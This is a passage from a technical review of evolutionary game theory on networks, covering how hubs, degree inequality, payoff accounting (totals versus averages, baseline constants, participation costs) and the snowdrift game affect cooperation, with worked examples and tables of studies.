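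The weakened hub may then switch to cooperation, but it needs a successful cooperator to copy. If one of its neighbours is a cooperating hub that earns 19, the weakened hub has about a 3% chance of switching each round. A cooperator with only four neighbours, one of whom is the defecting hub, earns at most 3, so the hub would not copy it. Links between hubs can therefore help cooperation, which fits the advantage of the original Barabási–Albert networks over those with swapped links. Santos and colleagues attribute that advantage to the clusters that cooperating hubs can form with one another.

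The same calculation suggests why a negative S harms cooperation more than a high T does on scale-free networks. If S is −0.5 instead of 0, the cooperating hub with ten defecting neighbours starts with a payoff of 5 instead of 10. If S is −1, it starts with 0. A higher T raises defectors' payoffs but doesn't lower the cooperating hub's, and a defecting hub still loses that higher payoff as its neighbours copy it.

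### Coexistence or all-or-nothing

A hub can spread cooperation only if cooperators first take it over. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, studied how this changes the way the whole population evolves. They compared random regular graphs, made by swapping links, with Barabási–Albert networks. Both had 1,000 players and an average degree of 4. Players played a prisoner's dilemma with T = B and S = 1 − B, and updated their strategies by the Fermi rule using accumulated payoffs.

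For each share of cooperators, Pinheiro and colleagues calculated the chance that the number of cooperators would rise by one in the next step, minus the chance that it would fall by one. They averaged this difference over 20 million runs on 1,000 networks of each type. A positive value means cooperation tends to grow from that share.

On the random regular graphs, the value was negative when cooperators were very rare, positive above a low threshold, and negative again when they were common. The population therefore tended to settle into a mix of cooperators and defectors, as a well-mixed population does in the snowdrift game. On the Barabási–Albert networks, the threshold was much higher, but above it cooperation tended to grow until almost everyone cooperated. This resembles a stag hunt in a well-mixed population, even though each pair of players still played a prisoner's dilemma.

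Hubs therefore make it harder for a few isolated cooperators to spread, and they make individual runs less predictable. Pinheiro and colleagues show two runs on Barabási–Albert networks that both began with 50% cooperators, with B = 1.25 and weak selection (β = 0.1). One ended in full cooperation and the other in full defection. If half of all runs went each way, the average would be 50% cooperators, even though neither population settled at that level. Most of these studies report averages over many runs, which can't distinguish this outcome from stable coexistence.

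The threshold also falls during a run, because the cooperators start out scattered at random and then gather around hubs. A population can therefore begin below the threshold, lose some cooperators, and still recover if enough remain once the threshold has fallen.

### Random graphs with and without equal degrees

Much smaller differences in degree still matter. In *Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma in Random Graphs*, Durán and Mulet (2005) compared two kinds of random graph with the same average degree. In one, every player had the same number of neighbours, and in the other, the number followed a Poisson distribution. Both kinds have few triangles, so clustering can't explain a difference between them. Players imitated their highest-scoring neighbour, with S = P = 0 and T between 1 and 2.

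On the equal-degree graphs, the share of cooperators changed in jumps as T rose. The jumps occurred at the temptations where a cooperator can tie with a defector. With four neighbours, there are only two such values between 1 and 2, namely 4/3 and 3/2. With five, there are four: 5/4, 4/3, 3/2 and 5/3. The largest changes divide the games into ranges:

- When T is below k/(k − 1), a cooperator earns more than any defector who has fewer cooperating neighbours than it has. Cooperation is at its highest in this range.
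- When T is above 3/2, defectors win nearly every contest at a border, and only a minority cooperates.
- Between these values, the share of cooperators can keep fluctuating if players have five or more neighbours.

With four neighbours, Durán and Mulet found no fluctuating range, and cooperation fell to its low level at T = 4/3. They could not derive this result and suggested that the lack of spatial arrangement may be the reason.

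When degrees vary, there are far more jumps. Only five values of T between 1 and 2 can produce a tie if nobody has more than six neighbours, compared with 39 if one player has 16. On large graphs, cooperation therefore seemed to decline smoothly as T rose. The share of cooperators also did not settle at a fixed level for any value of T.

More players cooperated on the graphs with unequal degrees, and at an average of six neighbours this was true for every temptation that Durán and Mulet plotted. They attribute the gain to well-connected cooperators, who keep cooperating at high temptations and become the centres of surviving groups. The result appears on an ordinary random graph with imitation of the best, so it requires neither a power-law degree distribution nor the replicator rule.

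### Jumps on real acquaintance networks

Real networks also have hubs, but the links between hubs can differ from those in a model. In *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks*, Holme, Trusina and colleagues (2003) ran Nowak and May's game on contacts in two online communities, a network of email exchanges, and friendships in a karate club of 34 members. Players imitated their highest-scoring neighbour but did the opposite at random, typically once in a thousand decisions.

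Cooperation on a regular lattice fluctuates around one level, but on the real networks it stayed near one level for a long time and then jumped to another, with brief spikes in between. In one run, a single player's random change moved the population from about 65% cooperators to about 35%.

Only players with many neighbours could cause such a jump. In the examples that Holme and colleagues examined, the players whose switching made the most difference all had at least 111 neighbours. But having many neighbours was not enough. On average, only five or six of the ten best-connected players were among the ten whose switching made the most difference at a given moment.

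The timing of a switch also mattered. In one state of the karate club, the members alternated between two arrangements of strategies. Almost nothing changed if the best-connected defector, who had 17 neighbours, switched to cooperating during one arrangement, but everyone cooperated in the next round if the change came during the other.

Holme and colleagues trace the jumps to hubs that have few links to each other. In each online network, they counted how many links each of the ten best-connected players had to the other nine. For comparison, they swapped links at random while keeping every player's degree the same.

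| Network | Players | Average links to the other top ten | Average after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First online community | 29,341 | 1.6 | 6.0 |
| Second online community | 50,259 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Email | 40,346 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

If hubs have few links to each other, some can cooperate while others defect, and the population can settle in several different states. If they are closely linked, they tend to adopt the same strategy. After Holme and colleagues swapped the links, the spikes remained but the separate levels disappeared. In Barabási–Albert networks of 20,000 players, they found that removing the links among a few top hubs produced jumps like those on the real networks. Adding every missing link among the top hubs got rid of the jumps and kept cooperation high, but the temporary collapses became larger and lasted longer.

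The high cooperation on Barabási–Albert networks may therefore not carry over to real networks with equally large hubs. In these three online networks, the hubs were linked to each other less than chance would predict, while in the model they are linked to each other more. Holme and colleagues leave open whether offline acquaintances have the same pattern.

Groups of players can matter as much as individual hubs. In *Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks*, Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez (2008) found very different levels of cooperation on two real social networks. They could not easily explain the difference using the networks' overall statistics, but they traced the levels of cooperation to the links inside and between each network's communities.

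### Too few hubs

Santos and colleagues conclude that more unequal degrees favour cooperation. Fu and colleagues show that this stops being true when the inequality is concentrated in one player. They placed 2,001 players on a ring with four neighbours each and added 1,000 shortcuts. Each shortcut had to connect to at least one player from a chosen set of hubs. They changed only the size of that set, which made degrees more or less unequal but kept the average at about five.

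If every player belongs to the set, the shortcuts are scattered evenly. With 41 hubs, each has about 29 neighbours, and with only one, it has about 1,000, half the population. Players followed the replicator rule with accumulated payoffs, and S and P were 0.

Cooperation was highest when a small share of the players were hubs. It was lower with a single hub. Cooperators almost died out at high temptations when the shortcuts were scattered evenly. Increasing the number of shortcuts from 800 to 1,200 raised cooperation at T = 1.1, but cooperation still peaked at an intermediate number of hubs.

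According to Fu and colleagues, cooperation is low with a single hub because no other hub can correct it if it defects. Defection then spreads across the ring, and the population can hardly recover. With several hubs, some may still cooperate and help restore cooperation around one that has defected. This agrees with the worked example, in which a defecting hub needed a successful cooperating hub to copy.

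Triangles and short paths should both have helped the network with one hub, so neither can explain its poor result. Linking half the population to the same player makes nearly all routes very short. It also adds about 1,000 triangles to the ring's 2,001, because many neighbours on the ring now share the hub as a contact. However, the peak depends on how players count their earnings. With averaged payoffs, the number of hubs made almost no difference.

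### Which small-world results remain

Several of the main results on clustering came from networks with equal degrees, so unequal degrees can't explain them. Masuda and Aihara gave every player eight neighbours and found that rewiring lowered cooperation at intermediate temptations to defect and made the population settle faster. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman also held degrees fixed, and showed that the effect of clustering depends on how many players cooperate at the start. By contrast, Hauert and Szabó found that random links can help cooperators when copying is noisy, but they gave every player four neighbours, so this result doesn't depend on hubs either.

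Abramson and Kuperman's result is less certain because they used ordinary rewiring, which makes degrees more unequal as p rises. Unequal degrees probably don't explain the peak in defection at p = 0.1, since they would be expected to help cooperators under the rules used. They could explain some of the recovery in cooperation on more random networks, but probably not all of it. Kuperman and Risau-Gusman saw a similar recovery without unequal degrees, and with four neighbours, T = 1.2 lies in the range where Durán and Mulet's equal-degree random graphs had their highest cooperation. It is unknown how much lower Abramson and Kuperman's curve would have been at p = 1 if everyone had kept four neighbours.

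Where ordinary rewiring reduced cooperation and players added up their payoffs, the loss of compact clusters may have lowered cooperation by more than the overall drop, because unequal degrees were offsetting part of the loss. Where cooperation rose, the increase can't be credited to short paths or small-world structure until someone repeats the experiment with equal degrees. Such a repetition changed the result in Ren and colleagues' case, where an intermediate amount of randomness was best only when everyone had the same number of neighbours.

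## Adding up payoffs or averaging them

In Fu and colleagues' experiment, the number of hubs made almost no difference once players averaged their payoffs. Some of the advantage that researchers attribute to a network may therefore come from how they count payoffs.

### Why most studies added payoffs up

On a lattice the choice hardly matters, because each total is k times the average. Under imitation of the best, the same neighbour has the highest payoff either way. Copying probabilities under the replicator and Moran rules don't change either, because both rules divide by a quantity that grows in proportion to the payoffs. Only the Fermi rule is affected, because multiplying payoff differences by k has the same effect as multiplying the selection intensity β by k.

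Even on a lattice, the choice between adding up payoffs and averaging them can determine whether cooperators survive. On the square lattice with four neighbours and added payoffs, cooperators at T = 1.03 could not survive noise above K = 1.15. If players averaged their payoffs, K = 0.4 would have the same effect as K = 1.6 with added payoffs, and cooperators would die out. Dividing K by four when payoffs are averaged restores the original result exactly, so on a lattice the two methods differ only in scale.

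Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, note that researchers used adding and averaging interchangeably for this reason. Most researchers kept adding payoffs when they moved to irregular networks. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, give the usual justification, which is that some people have more contacts than others, perhaps because of better social skills or more opportunities, and a total reflects this.

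They also give two arguments for averaging. Time is limited, so someone with many contacts probably sees each of them less often. And if relationships take effort to maintain, an average roughly accounts for that effort, while a total leaves it out.

Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci had raised a related worry two years earlier, in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* (2007). They point out that links cost nothing in the Barabási–Albert model, and that players start on a finished network that already favours some of them. In a real population, the costs and results of the games would affect which links form.

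### A constant that changes who is ahead

Roca and colleagues' warning about setting P to 0 on irregular networks follows from a short derivation by Luthi and colleagues.

Suppose we add a constant a to R, S, T and P. A player with k_i neighbours plays k_i games, so its total rises by a for each of them:

$$\pi_i' = \pi_i + a\,k_i.$$

The highest and lowest payoffs rise together, so the constant Φ in the replicator rule stays the same. The probability that player i copies neighbour j becomes

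$$p_{ij}' = \frac{\pi_j - \pi_i}{\Phi} + \frac{a\,(k_j - k_i)}{\Phi},$$

or zero if this is negative. The second term vanishes if both players have the same number of neighbours. Otherwise, a positive constant makes players more likely to copy better-connected neighbours, whatever their strategy, and a negative constant does the reverse. Averaged payoffs avoid the problem, because every average rises by exactly a and the differences stay the same.

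Take R = 1, S = P = 0 and T = 1.5. A defector has two neighbours, both cooperators. One of them has six neighbours, four of whom cooperate. These are the payoffs of the defector and that cooperator before and after we subtract 1 from every entry in the matrix:

| | Defector | Cooperator | Who is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 3 | 4 | Cooperator |
| Total after subtracting 1 | 1 | −2 | Defector |
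| Average | 1.5 | 0.67 | Defector |
| Average after subtracting 1 | 0.5 | −0.33 | Defector |

With the original totals, if the defector compares itself with this cooperator, it copies the cooperator with probability 1/9. After the subtraction, the defector never copies the cooperator, but the cooperator copies the defector with probability 3/9 if it picks the defector for comparison. Subtracting anything more than 0.25 puts the defector ahead, even though it doesn't change how much each player gains or loses by switching strategy in any single game.

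If players add up their payoffs on an irregular network, S and T no longer describe the game completely. The payoff for mutual defection also matters, and the usual S-T plane covers only the games in which that payoff is zero.

Adding a constant to every payoff, or subtracting one, has a large effect in simulations. Tomassini and colleagues put 10,000 players on Barabási–Albert networks with an average of four neighbours. Cooperation fell when they subtracted 1 from every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. When they added 5 instead, some runs ended with high cooperation and others with mass defection.

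Luthi and colleagues did the same with the snowdrift game, using 4,900 players and 50 runs for each game. When they subtracted 1 from every payoff, scale-free networks had fewer cooperators than a square lattice. When they added 1, scale-free networks had no more cooperators than random graphs, and results varied widely from run to run.

Adding a positive constant to every payoff can also hurt cooperation, because it strengthens defecting hubs as well as cooperating ones. With P = 0, a defecting hub earns nothing once all its neighbours have copied it, which gives cooperators a chance to win it back. If we add 1 to every payoff, a defecting hub with 20 defecting neighbours still earns 20. A cooperating neighbour with four links earns at most 7 (2 from each of three cooperators and 1 from the hub), so the hub won't copy it. Whichever strategy takes the main hubs first is then hard to displace,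 which would explain why the runs with 5 added ended so differently.

### When taking part has a cost

A negative constant can be read as the cost of taking part in each game. Masuda (2007), in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, subtracted such a cost, h, from every payoff. He compared Barabási–Albert networks with random regular graphs, each with 5,000 players and an average of eight neighbours. Players followed the replicator rule, with R = 1 and S = P = 0 before the cost was subtracted.

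The cost made no difference on the random regular graphs. On the scale-free networks, there were three ranges:

- When h was below about 0.24, players with more neighbours earned more, and hubs spread cooperation as in earlier studies.
- When h was between about 0.24 and 2, players with more neighbours earned less. Hubs now copied players with few neighbours and changed strategy more often than they did.
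- When h was above about 2, players with few neighbours almost never changed strategy, because they lost so much less than everyone else.

The advantage of the scale-free networks disappeared within the middle range. At h = 0.3 they had more cooperators than the random regular graphs only for T up to 1.4, at h = 0.6 only for T up to 1.1, and at h = 1 they had no advantage. Their apparent advantage above h = 2 was only a result of how slowly the population changed. About half the players still cooperated after 5,000 rounds because half had cooperated at the start, and some players kept their first strategy for more than 300,000 rounds.

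A cost h of 0.24 per link is small compared with the payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation, but a hub incurs it on every one of its many links. Suppose a cooperating hub has 20 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, and one of its defecting neighbours has four links, with the hub as its only cooperating neighbour. At T = 1.5, the hub earns 10 − 20h and the defector earns 1.5 − 4h, so the hub earns more only if h is below about 0.53. This limit is lower when fewer of the hub's neighbours cooperate. Tomassini and colleagues observed that cooperation usually falls at the start of a run, so many hubs face a lower limit just when they need to convert their neighbours to cooperation.

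Masuda found the same three ranges in the snowdrift game, although the cost reduced cooperation less there. He also reports that cooperators lose the smaller advantage they have on Erdős–Rényi graphs, so the objection doesn't depend on the extreme hubs of scale-free networks. He suggests that the higher-cost ranges may fit environmental problems and political conflicts, where people often have to take part and even the best available outcome is bad.

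In a textbook chapter, *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) repeated the test with a strict prisoner's dilemma (T = 1.1875, S = −0.1875) and 10,000 simulated players on a scale-free network. Nearly everyone cooperated when players added up their payoffs. Subtracting 0.25 from every payoff lowered cooperation considerably, and averaging payoffs instead of adding them reduced it to a very low level. The chapter shows one representative run of each kind, so the results confirm the direction of these effects but don't measure their size precisely.

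### The star graph, and whether P = 0 is harmless

Maciejewski and colleagues calculated the effect of the two methods exactly on a star, in which one hub is linked to N other players who have no other links. Players follow the Fermi rule with very weak selection. A strategy counts as favoured if it replaces the other more often than the other replaces it, once we allow for how often each kind of newcomer appears. Cooperation is favoured when

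$$T - S < \frac{2N(N+1)}{N^2+4N-1} \quad \text{(added up)}, \qquad T - S < \frac{N-1}{2N} \quad \text{(averaged)}.$$

On a very large star, cooperation is favoured when T − S is below 2 if payoffs are added, or below 1/2 if they are averaged. In a game where a cooperator pays c to give its partner b, T − S equals (b + c)/(b − c). With added payoffs, cooperation is therefore favoured when b is more than three times c. (On a star with only ten outer players, b has to be about 4.4 times c.) With averaged payoffs it is never favoured, because (b + c)/(b − c) is always above 1.

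Averaging is so harmful here because it changes what a cooperator's help is worth. Cooperating lowers an outer player's average by the full cost c but raises the hub's by only b/N. The hub's average falls by just c/N for each outer player it helps, and that player's average rises by the full b. Nearly all players are outer players, so they face the worse terms. Maciejewski and colleagues see this as an argument for adding payoffs, because then everyone plays the same game, though some play it more often. With averaging, the game itself depends on a player's position.

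They also simulated lattices and scale-free networks of 2,500 players. With added payoffs, the scale-free networks had more cooperation than the lattices in all three dilemmas. With averaged payoffs, this advantage was much smaller, and in games where T was below 1 + S, the scale-free networks had less cooperation than the lattices.

In the same paper they say that setting R = 1 and P = 0 loses no generality. Their reason is that adding a constant κ to the payoffs only changes everyone's baseline fitness, from 1 to e^(δκ), where δ is the strength of selection. That is correct for averages. But if players add up their payoffs, the constant counts once per game, and a player who plays n_i games has its fitness multiplied by

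$$e^{\delta \kappa n_i}.$$

This factor is the same for everyone only if everyone plays the same number of games. The remark therefore doesn't hold for added payoffs on irregular networks, the case where they find that unequal degrees help cooperation. They come close to recognising this in their analysis of the star, where they note that, because of their choice of matrix, the hub earns no more than anyone else in a population of defectors.

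Even so, their results for the star hold whatever the baseline. When selection is very weak, the effects of the four payoffs on the outcome add together, so adding a constant to every payoff is like adding a second game in which everyone earns the same amount whatever they do. That game favours well-connected players, but it can't favour cooperators over defectors, so the condition that b must exceed 3c on a large star doesn't depend on P = 0. This argument fails when payoffs strongly affect copying, as they did in Masuda's simulations and those of Luthi and colleagues.

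### Between a total and an average

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, studied what happens between the two methods. If a player with k neighbours has a total of π, its payoff for copying purposes is

$$\bar\pi = \alpha\,\pi + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\pi}{k}.$$

Players used total payoffs at α = 1 and average payoffs at α = 0. The networks were scale-free with an average of four neighbours per player, S and P were 0, and players followed the replicator rule.

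Cooperators dominated for every T between 1 and 2 when payoffs were added up, but practically died out above T = 1.2 when payoffs were averaged, much as they do on regular networks. Between these extremes, cooperation declined steadily as α fell. Tomassini and colleagues had found a similar decline when they divided each total by a power of k and raised the exponent from 0 (a total) to 1 (an average).

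Szolnoki and colleagues were surprised to find that the hubs stayed mostly cooperative until α was almost zero, even when cooperation in the rest of the population had fallen a long way. Rewriting the formula makes this less surprising:

$$\bar\pi = \frac{\pi}{k}\,[1 + \alpha(k-1)].$$

Giving the total a small weight in the mixture is enough to keep hubs well ahead. At α = 0.1, the mixture multiplies the average payoff of a hub with 20 neighbours by 2.9, but that of a player with two neighbours by only 1.1.

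They also tracked who copied whom. For every α above zero, strategies spread mainly from players with many neighbours to players with few. At α = 0 the direction reversed. Under averaging, a defector whose two neighbours are both cooperating hubs earns T. A cooperating hub can't average more than 1, so the defector is ahead whenever T is above 1. With totals, at T = 1.5, the defector would earn 3 and a hub with 19 cooperating neighbours would earn 19. Averaging therefore cancels the benefit of having many neighbours and can also lead cooperating hubs to copy poorly connected defectors. Luthi and colleagues count this as a weakness of the method.

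Every mixture of the two methods has the same problem with the constant. Adding a constant a to every payoff raises Szolnoki and colleagues' measure by a[1 + α(k − 1)], which depends on k unless α is zero.

The number of links also affects how much cooperation differs between adding payoffs up and averaging them. In *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, Ichinose and Sayama (2014) started with 5,000 defectors and let cooperators appear by rare random changes of strategy. Adding payoffs up led to more cooperation than averaging them. The gap narrowed as the average number of neighbours rose from two to eight, because cooperation fell when payoffs were added and rose when they were averaged. They attribute the fall to the starting conditions, since fewer defectors surround a new group of cooperators on a sparse network.

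Most of this cooperation depended on S being 0. Ichinose and Sayama also ran a game in which cooperators lose something when they meet a defector. Cooperation dropped sharply whether they added payoffs or averaged them, and the original pattern appeared only at the lowest temptation they tried, T = 1.1 with S = −0.1.

### A corrected total

Luthi and colleagues wanted a measure that still rewards players for having many neighbours but doesn't depend on a constant. They subtract a safe payoff, π_γ, from the result of every game:

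$$\tilde\pi_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} (\pi_{ij} - \pi_\gamma).$$

Here π_ij is what player i earns against neighbour j. The safe payoff is the most that a player can guarantee itself in one game. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt this is P, which a player secures by defecting. In the snowdrift game it is S, which a player secures by cooperating. Adding a constant to every payoff raises the safe payoff by the same amount, so the constant cancels out of the corrected totals. In the example with the defector and the cooperator, these totals are 3 and 4 both before and after we subtract 1 from every payoff.

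Luthi and colleagues also changed the replicator rule. Under the usual rule, with S = P = 0, a cooperator whose three neighbours are all defectors earning 3T is certain to copy one of them. With six such neighbours, the chance falls to one half, even though twice as many successful defectors surround the cooperator. They therefore divided the payoff difference by the largest gap possible between the two players being compared, which makes the chance 1 in both cases.

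With the corrected total, shifting the payoffs by a constant did not change cooperation on scale-free networks, apart from small random differences. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was lower than with ordinary totals but higher than with averages, and unequal numbers of neighbours still helped cooperators. The benefit of hubs therefore does not come only from an arbitrary constant in the payoffs.

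Luthi and colleagues ran this comparison with S = 0 and P between 0 and 1, so with ordinary totals, hubs gained even from mutual defection. If P is 0, the safe payoff in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt is also 0, and the corrected total equals the ordinary one. Many studies that used ordinary totals were therefore already using the corrected measure in those two games, though not in the snowdrift game.

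The correction makes results comparable, but we can't use it to work out the cost of a contact. Masuda's participation cost lowers every payoff and the safe payoff by the same amount, so it cancels out of the corrected total. If contacts are costly, that cost should count against players who have many of them. The right baseline therefore depends on the population a study is meant to represent.

### Playing only some neighbours

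Another solution is to let everyone play the same number of games. In Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2013), *Games on graphs*, each player picks one random neighbour per round and scores only that game. Adding a constant to the game's payoffs then changes every player's score by the same amount. Over many rounds a player's mean score matches its averaged payoff, so one might expect the same results as with averaging.

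Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on two lattices, a Watts–Strogatz network, and a scale-free network, each with 2,601 players. They tried five copying rules, two starting shares of cooperators, and both synchronous and asynchronous updating. When players met one random neighbour, cooperation was generally higher, especially in games with T below 1 and S below 0, and it depended much less on the network and the starting share.

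They attribute the difference to these games having no overall energy function, unlike many physical systems. A simpler explanation may be that players copy in response to single results, not long-run averages. When T and S are both below 1, the highest possible payoff in one game is R = 1. A cooperator who has just met another cooperator then has the top score, and neighbours who imitate the best will copy that cooperator. When T is above 1, the top score goes to a defector who has just met a cooperator.

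That would also explain why Izquierdo and colleagues found the opposite effect in their prisoner's dilemma, where T was 1.1875. When players met one random neighbour per round, the whole population defected after a few rounds, an even worse result than with averaged payoffs. Playing one neighbour at a time can therefore help or harm cooperation, depending on the game.

Maciejewski and colleagues also limited the number of games, but let players accumulate payoffs from one game to the next. At each step a random player either plays a random neighbour, with probability ω, or considers copying one. Both players in a game add their payoffs to their totals, and when a player copies someone, the copier's total returns to zero. On average a player starts ω/(1 − ω) games between decisions about copying.

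When games were rare compared with those decisions, scale-free networks had more cooperation than lattices. When games were very frequent, cooperation was almost the same on both. Inequality had developed on the lattices as well. Players who happened to play more games had higher totals, so they rarely copied anyone and kept adding to their totals. If players carry their earnings forward, then, having equal numbers of neighbours doesn't guarantee that they play equal numbers of games.

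### Recent work

Studies still use both methods. *Phase transitions in the Prisoner's Dilemma game on scale-free networks* (2023) adds up payoffs, although it cites Masuda's result on participation costs. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) averages them and treats totals as a variation. It notes that the two methods agree under weak selection when everyone has an equivalent position in the network, but not otherwise.

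Averaging also weakens selection, which complicates comparisons between the methods. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (2026) studies populations whose members interact through more than one network. It notes that averaging can shrink the payoff differences between players even if β stays the same. Raising β corrects for this on a lattice, but no single value of β can do so on an irregular network, because players divide their payoffs by different numbers. A drop in cooperation after a switch to averages may therefore reflect both weaker hubs and weaker selection.

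Even when payoffs are added up, unequal degrees help cooperation only if players follow payoffs fairly consistently. In *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025), selection favoured cooperation in some prisoner's dilemmas on more unequal networks when random changes of strategy were rare. When such changes were frequent, it favoured cooperation only in the harmony game. Izquierdo and colleagues saw cooperation fall from nearly 100% to about 50% when players chose at random in 1% of their decisions.

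Unequal contacts can still benefit cooperation when payoffs are averaged. Chowdhury (2026), in *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks*, studies networks in which some links are stronger than others. Neighbours with a stronger link play each other more often and are more likely to replace each other. At each step, one player from the whole population reproduces, chosen with a probability that rises with its averaged payoff, and its offspring replaces a neighbour. If all links are equally strong and everyone has the same number of neighbours, this process never favours cooperation under weak selection.

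Chowdhury proves that unequal link strengths can change this. On any network with at least six players and a path passing through all of them, and for any b greater than c, some choice of link strengths makes weak selection favour cooperation. With these strengths, neighbours rarely replace the players in certain positions, but those players' offspring often replace the neighbours, so a small group with the same strategy forms around each of these players. Two such groups then compete almost as units. Members earn about b − c if their group cooperates and nothing if it defects.

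The closer b is to c, the more the link strengths have to differ, so the result proves what is possible but does not describe typical networks. It does show that averaging removes only the reward for playing more games, since a position can still help cooperators by protecting them from replacement. Because payoffs are averaged, the result also holds at any baseline.

### Which early results depend on the baseline

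The objection applies when players have different numbers of neighbours and add up their payoffs. It limits a result to the baseline the study used, usually P = 0, but doesn't make the result wrong.

Even small differences in degree can matter. In Abramson and Kuperman's networks, where players have four neighbours on average, the degree distribution at p = 0.1 implies that nearly half of linked pairs have unequal numbers of neighbours. Adding a constant to every payoff would change the payoff gap in all of those pairs. Abramson and Kuperman used only S = P = 0, so their peak in defection might be higher, lower or absent at another baseline.

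Masuda lists many of the early studies by the method they used. The table combines that list with the degrees on each study's networks.

| Study | Numbers of neighbours | Payoffs | Does the objection apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowak and May (1992) | Equal | Added up | No |
| Abramson and Kuperman (2001) | Unequal once rewired | Added up | Yes, on rewired networks |
| Cohen and colleagues (2001) | Equal on some networks, unequal on others | Averaged | No |
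| Kim and colleagues (2002) | Unequal | Averaged | No |
| Masuda and Aihara (2003) | Equal | Added up | No |
| Ifti and colleagues (2004) | Equal on lattices, unequal elsewhere | Added up | Yes, except on lattices |
| Durán and Mulet (2005) | Equal on some graphs, unequal on others | Added up | Yes, on the unequal graphs |
| Hauert and Szabó (2005) | Equal | Added up | No |
| Wu, Xu and colleagues (2005) | Unequal | Averaged | No |
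| Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) | Unequal | Added up | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues (2007) | Unequal | Both | Yes, where added up |

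## The snowdrift game, where clustering can reduce cooperation

Most of the studies in that table simulated the prisoner's dilemma or a game on its border, where cooperators die out unless the network structure helps them survive. In the snowdrift game, cooperators survive even in a well-mixed population, which settles into a stable mixture of the two strategies. A network can raise or lower the cooperators' share, and the triangles that help cooperators survive in the prisoner's dilemma can lower it.

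Biologists usually describe the game as a contest over a prize worth G. Two doves split the prize, and a dove who meets a hawk gives way and gets nothing. Two hawks fight until one takes the prize and the other suffers an injury that costs C, so each averages (G − C)/2. The injury costs more than the prize is worth. Doves are the cooperators and hawks are the defectors. If r is the ratio G/C, rescaling the payoffs to R = 1 and P = 0 gives

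$$S = 1 - r, \qquad T = 1 + r, \qquad x_e = 1 - r.$$

If clearing the road costs c and is worth b to each driver, the story of the two drivers gives the same formulas, with r = c/(2b − c). We can therefore compare studies that use different stories at the same value of r.

### Two verdicts on the lattice

In *Spatial evolutionary game theory* (1996), Killingback and Doebeli put hawks and doves on a lattice and often found more doves than in a well-mixed population. Hauert and Doebeli reached a different conclusion in *Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game* (2004). Their 2005 review, *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, reports that the lattice helps cooperators when r is very small, but leaves fewer of them than a well-mixed population has when r is moderate, and that they die out when r is high.

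The two studies used different copying rules. Killingback and Doebeli's players imitated their best neighbour, while Hauert and Doebeli's main results came from a spatial version of the replicator rule. The 2005 review calls the harmful effect robust to changes in the copying rule. But Tomassini, Luthi and Giacobini (2006), in *Hawks and Doves on Small-World Networks*, point out that Hauert and Doebeli also tried imitation of the best and got much the same result as the 1996 study. Hauert and Doebeli reported this only in their supplementary material.

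*Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002), an earlier survey of lattice games, had already found effects in both directions. Hauert used three copying rules and added up each player's payoffs. With four neighbours per player, the lattice generally favoured hawks. With eight, it favoured doves when T was roughly between 1 and 2 and hawks when T was higher. The result in the lower range depended heavily on the copying rule and the starting share of doves. Hauert measured each population after only 24 rounds, which he says tends to overstate the share of the rarer strategy.

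### Compact blocks and thin branches

Doebeli and Hauert attribute the reduced cooperation to the shape of the clusters. Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma survive in large, compact blocks, but in the snowdrift game they form thin, branching filaments, so more of them are next to defectors. In the Science News article *Generous Players*, Hauert said the result challenged a common belief that any spatial structure promotes cooperation.

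EvoLudo, Hauert's website of interactive simulations, describes how the filaments form when r is close to the value at which cooperators die out. A broad stripe of cooperators starts between defectors. Its straight edges hold at first, and cooperators even branch into the defectors' territory. Once the edges are ragged, defectors spread among the cooperators and reduce them to thin lines.

A ragged edge matters because hawks can earn less than doves along a straight one. For example, on a lattice with eight neighbours per player, averaged payoffs and r = 0.6, each hawk on a straight border touches three doves and averages 3 × 1.6/8, or 0.6. Each dove on the border touches five other doves and three hawks, and averages 0.775. A border hawk that compares itself with one of these doves may therefore switch.

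Now suppose the hawks on either side of it switch to dove first. The hawk left behind touches five doves and averages 1.0, while the doves around it average at most 0.925, so it won't switch and the doves may copy it. In general, a straight border of doves can advance when r is below 5/6, but a hawk left behind can switch only when r is below 1/2.

If all players imitate their best neighbour at the same time, all the hawks along a straight border become doves together. Random copying, or updating one player at a time, leaves some hawks among the new doves. This fits the finding that the lattice helps doves when all players imitate the best at once, although the actual simulations start with scattered doves rather than a straight border.

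### Hawks and doves on small-world networks

Tomassini and colleagues wanted to explain the conflicting results on lattices and to study networks between a lattice and a random graph. They placed 2,500 players, each with eight neighbours, on a 50 × 50 lattice. They then replaced each link, with probability p, by a link between two randomly chosen players, using p = 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 1. Because both ends of a link can move, p = 1 produces something close to an Erdős–Rényi graph, in which players have eight neighbours only on average.

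Tomassini and colleagues tried three copying rules, each with synchronous and asynchronous updating, and scored players by their average payoff. They started with half the players as doves, and starting with 10% or 90% made no qualitative difference. They ran every combination 50 times, each time on a new network for 5,000 steps, and averaged the share of doves over the last ten steps.

| Copying rule | Effect of the network |
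|---|---|
| Replicator | Fewer doves than in a well-mixed population, even on the random graph |
| Moran | Lattice and small worlds have more doves than the random graph at low r, and fewer at high r |
| Imitate the best | More doves than in a well-mixed population when all players update at once |

The small-world networks usually behaved more like the lattice than like the random graph. The timing of updates mattered less than the copying rule. Under imitation of the best, the share of doves changed in jumps as r rose.

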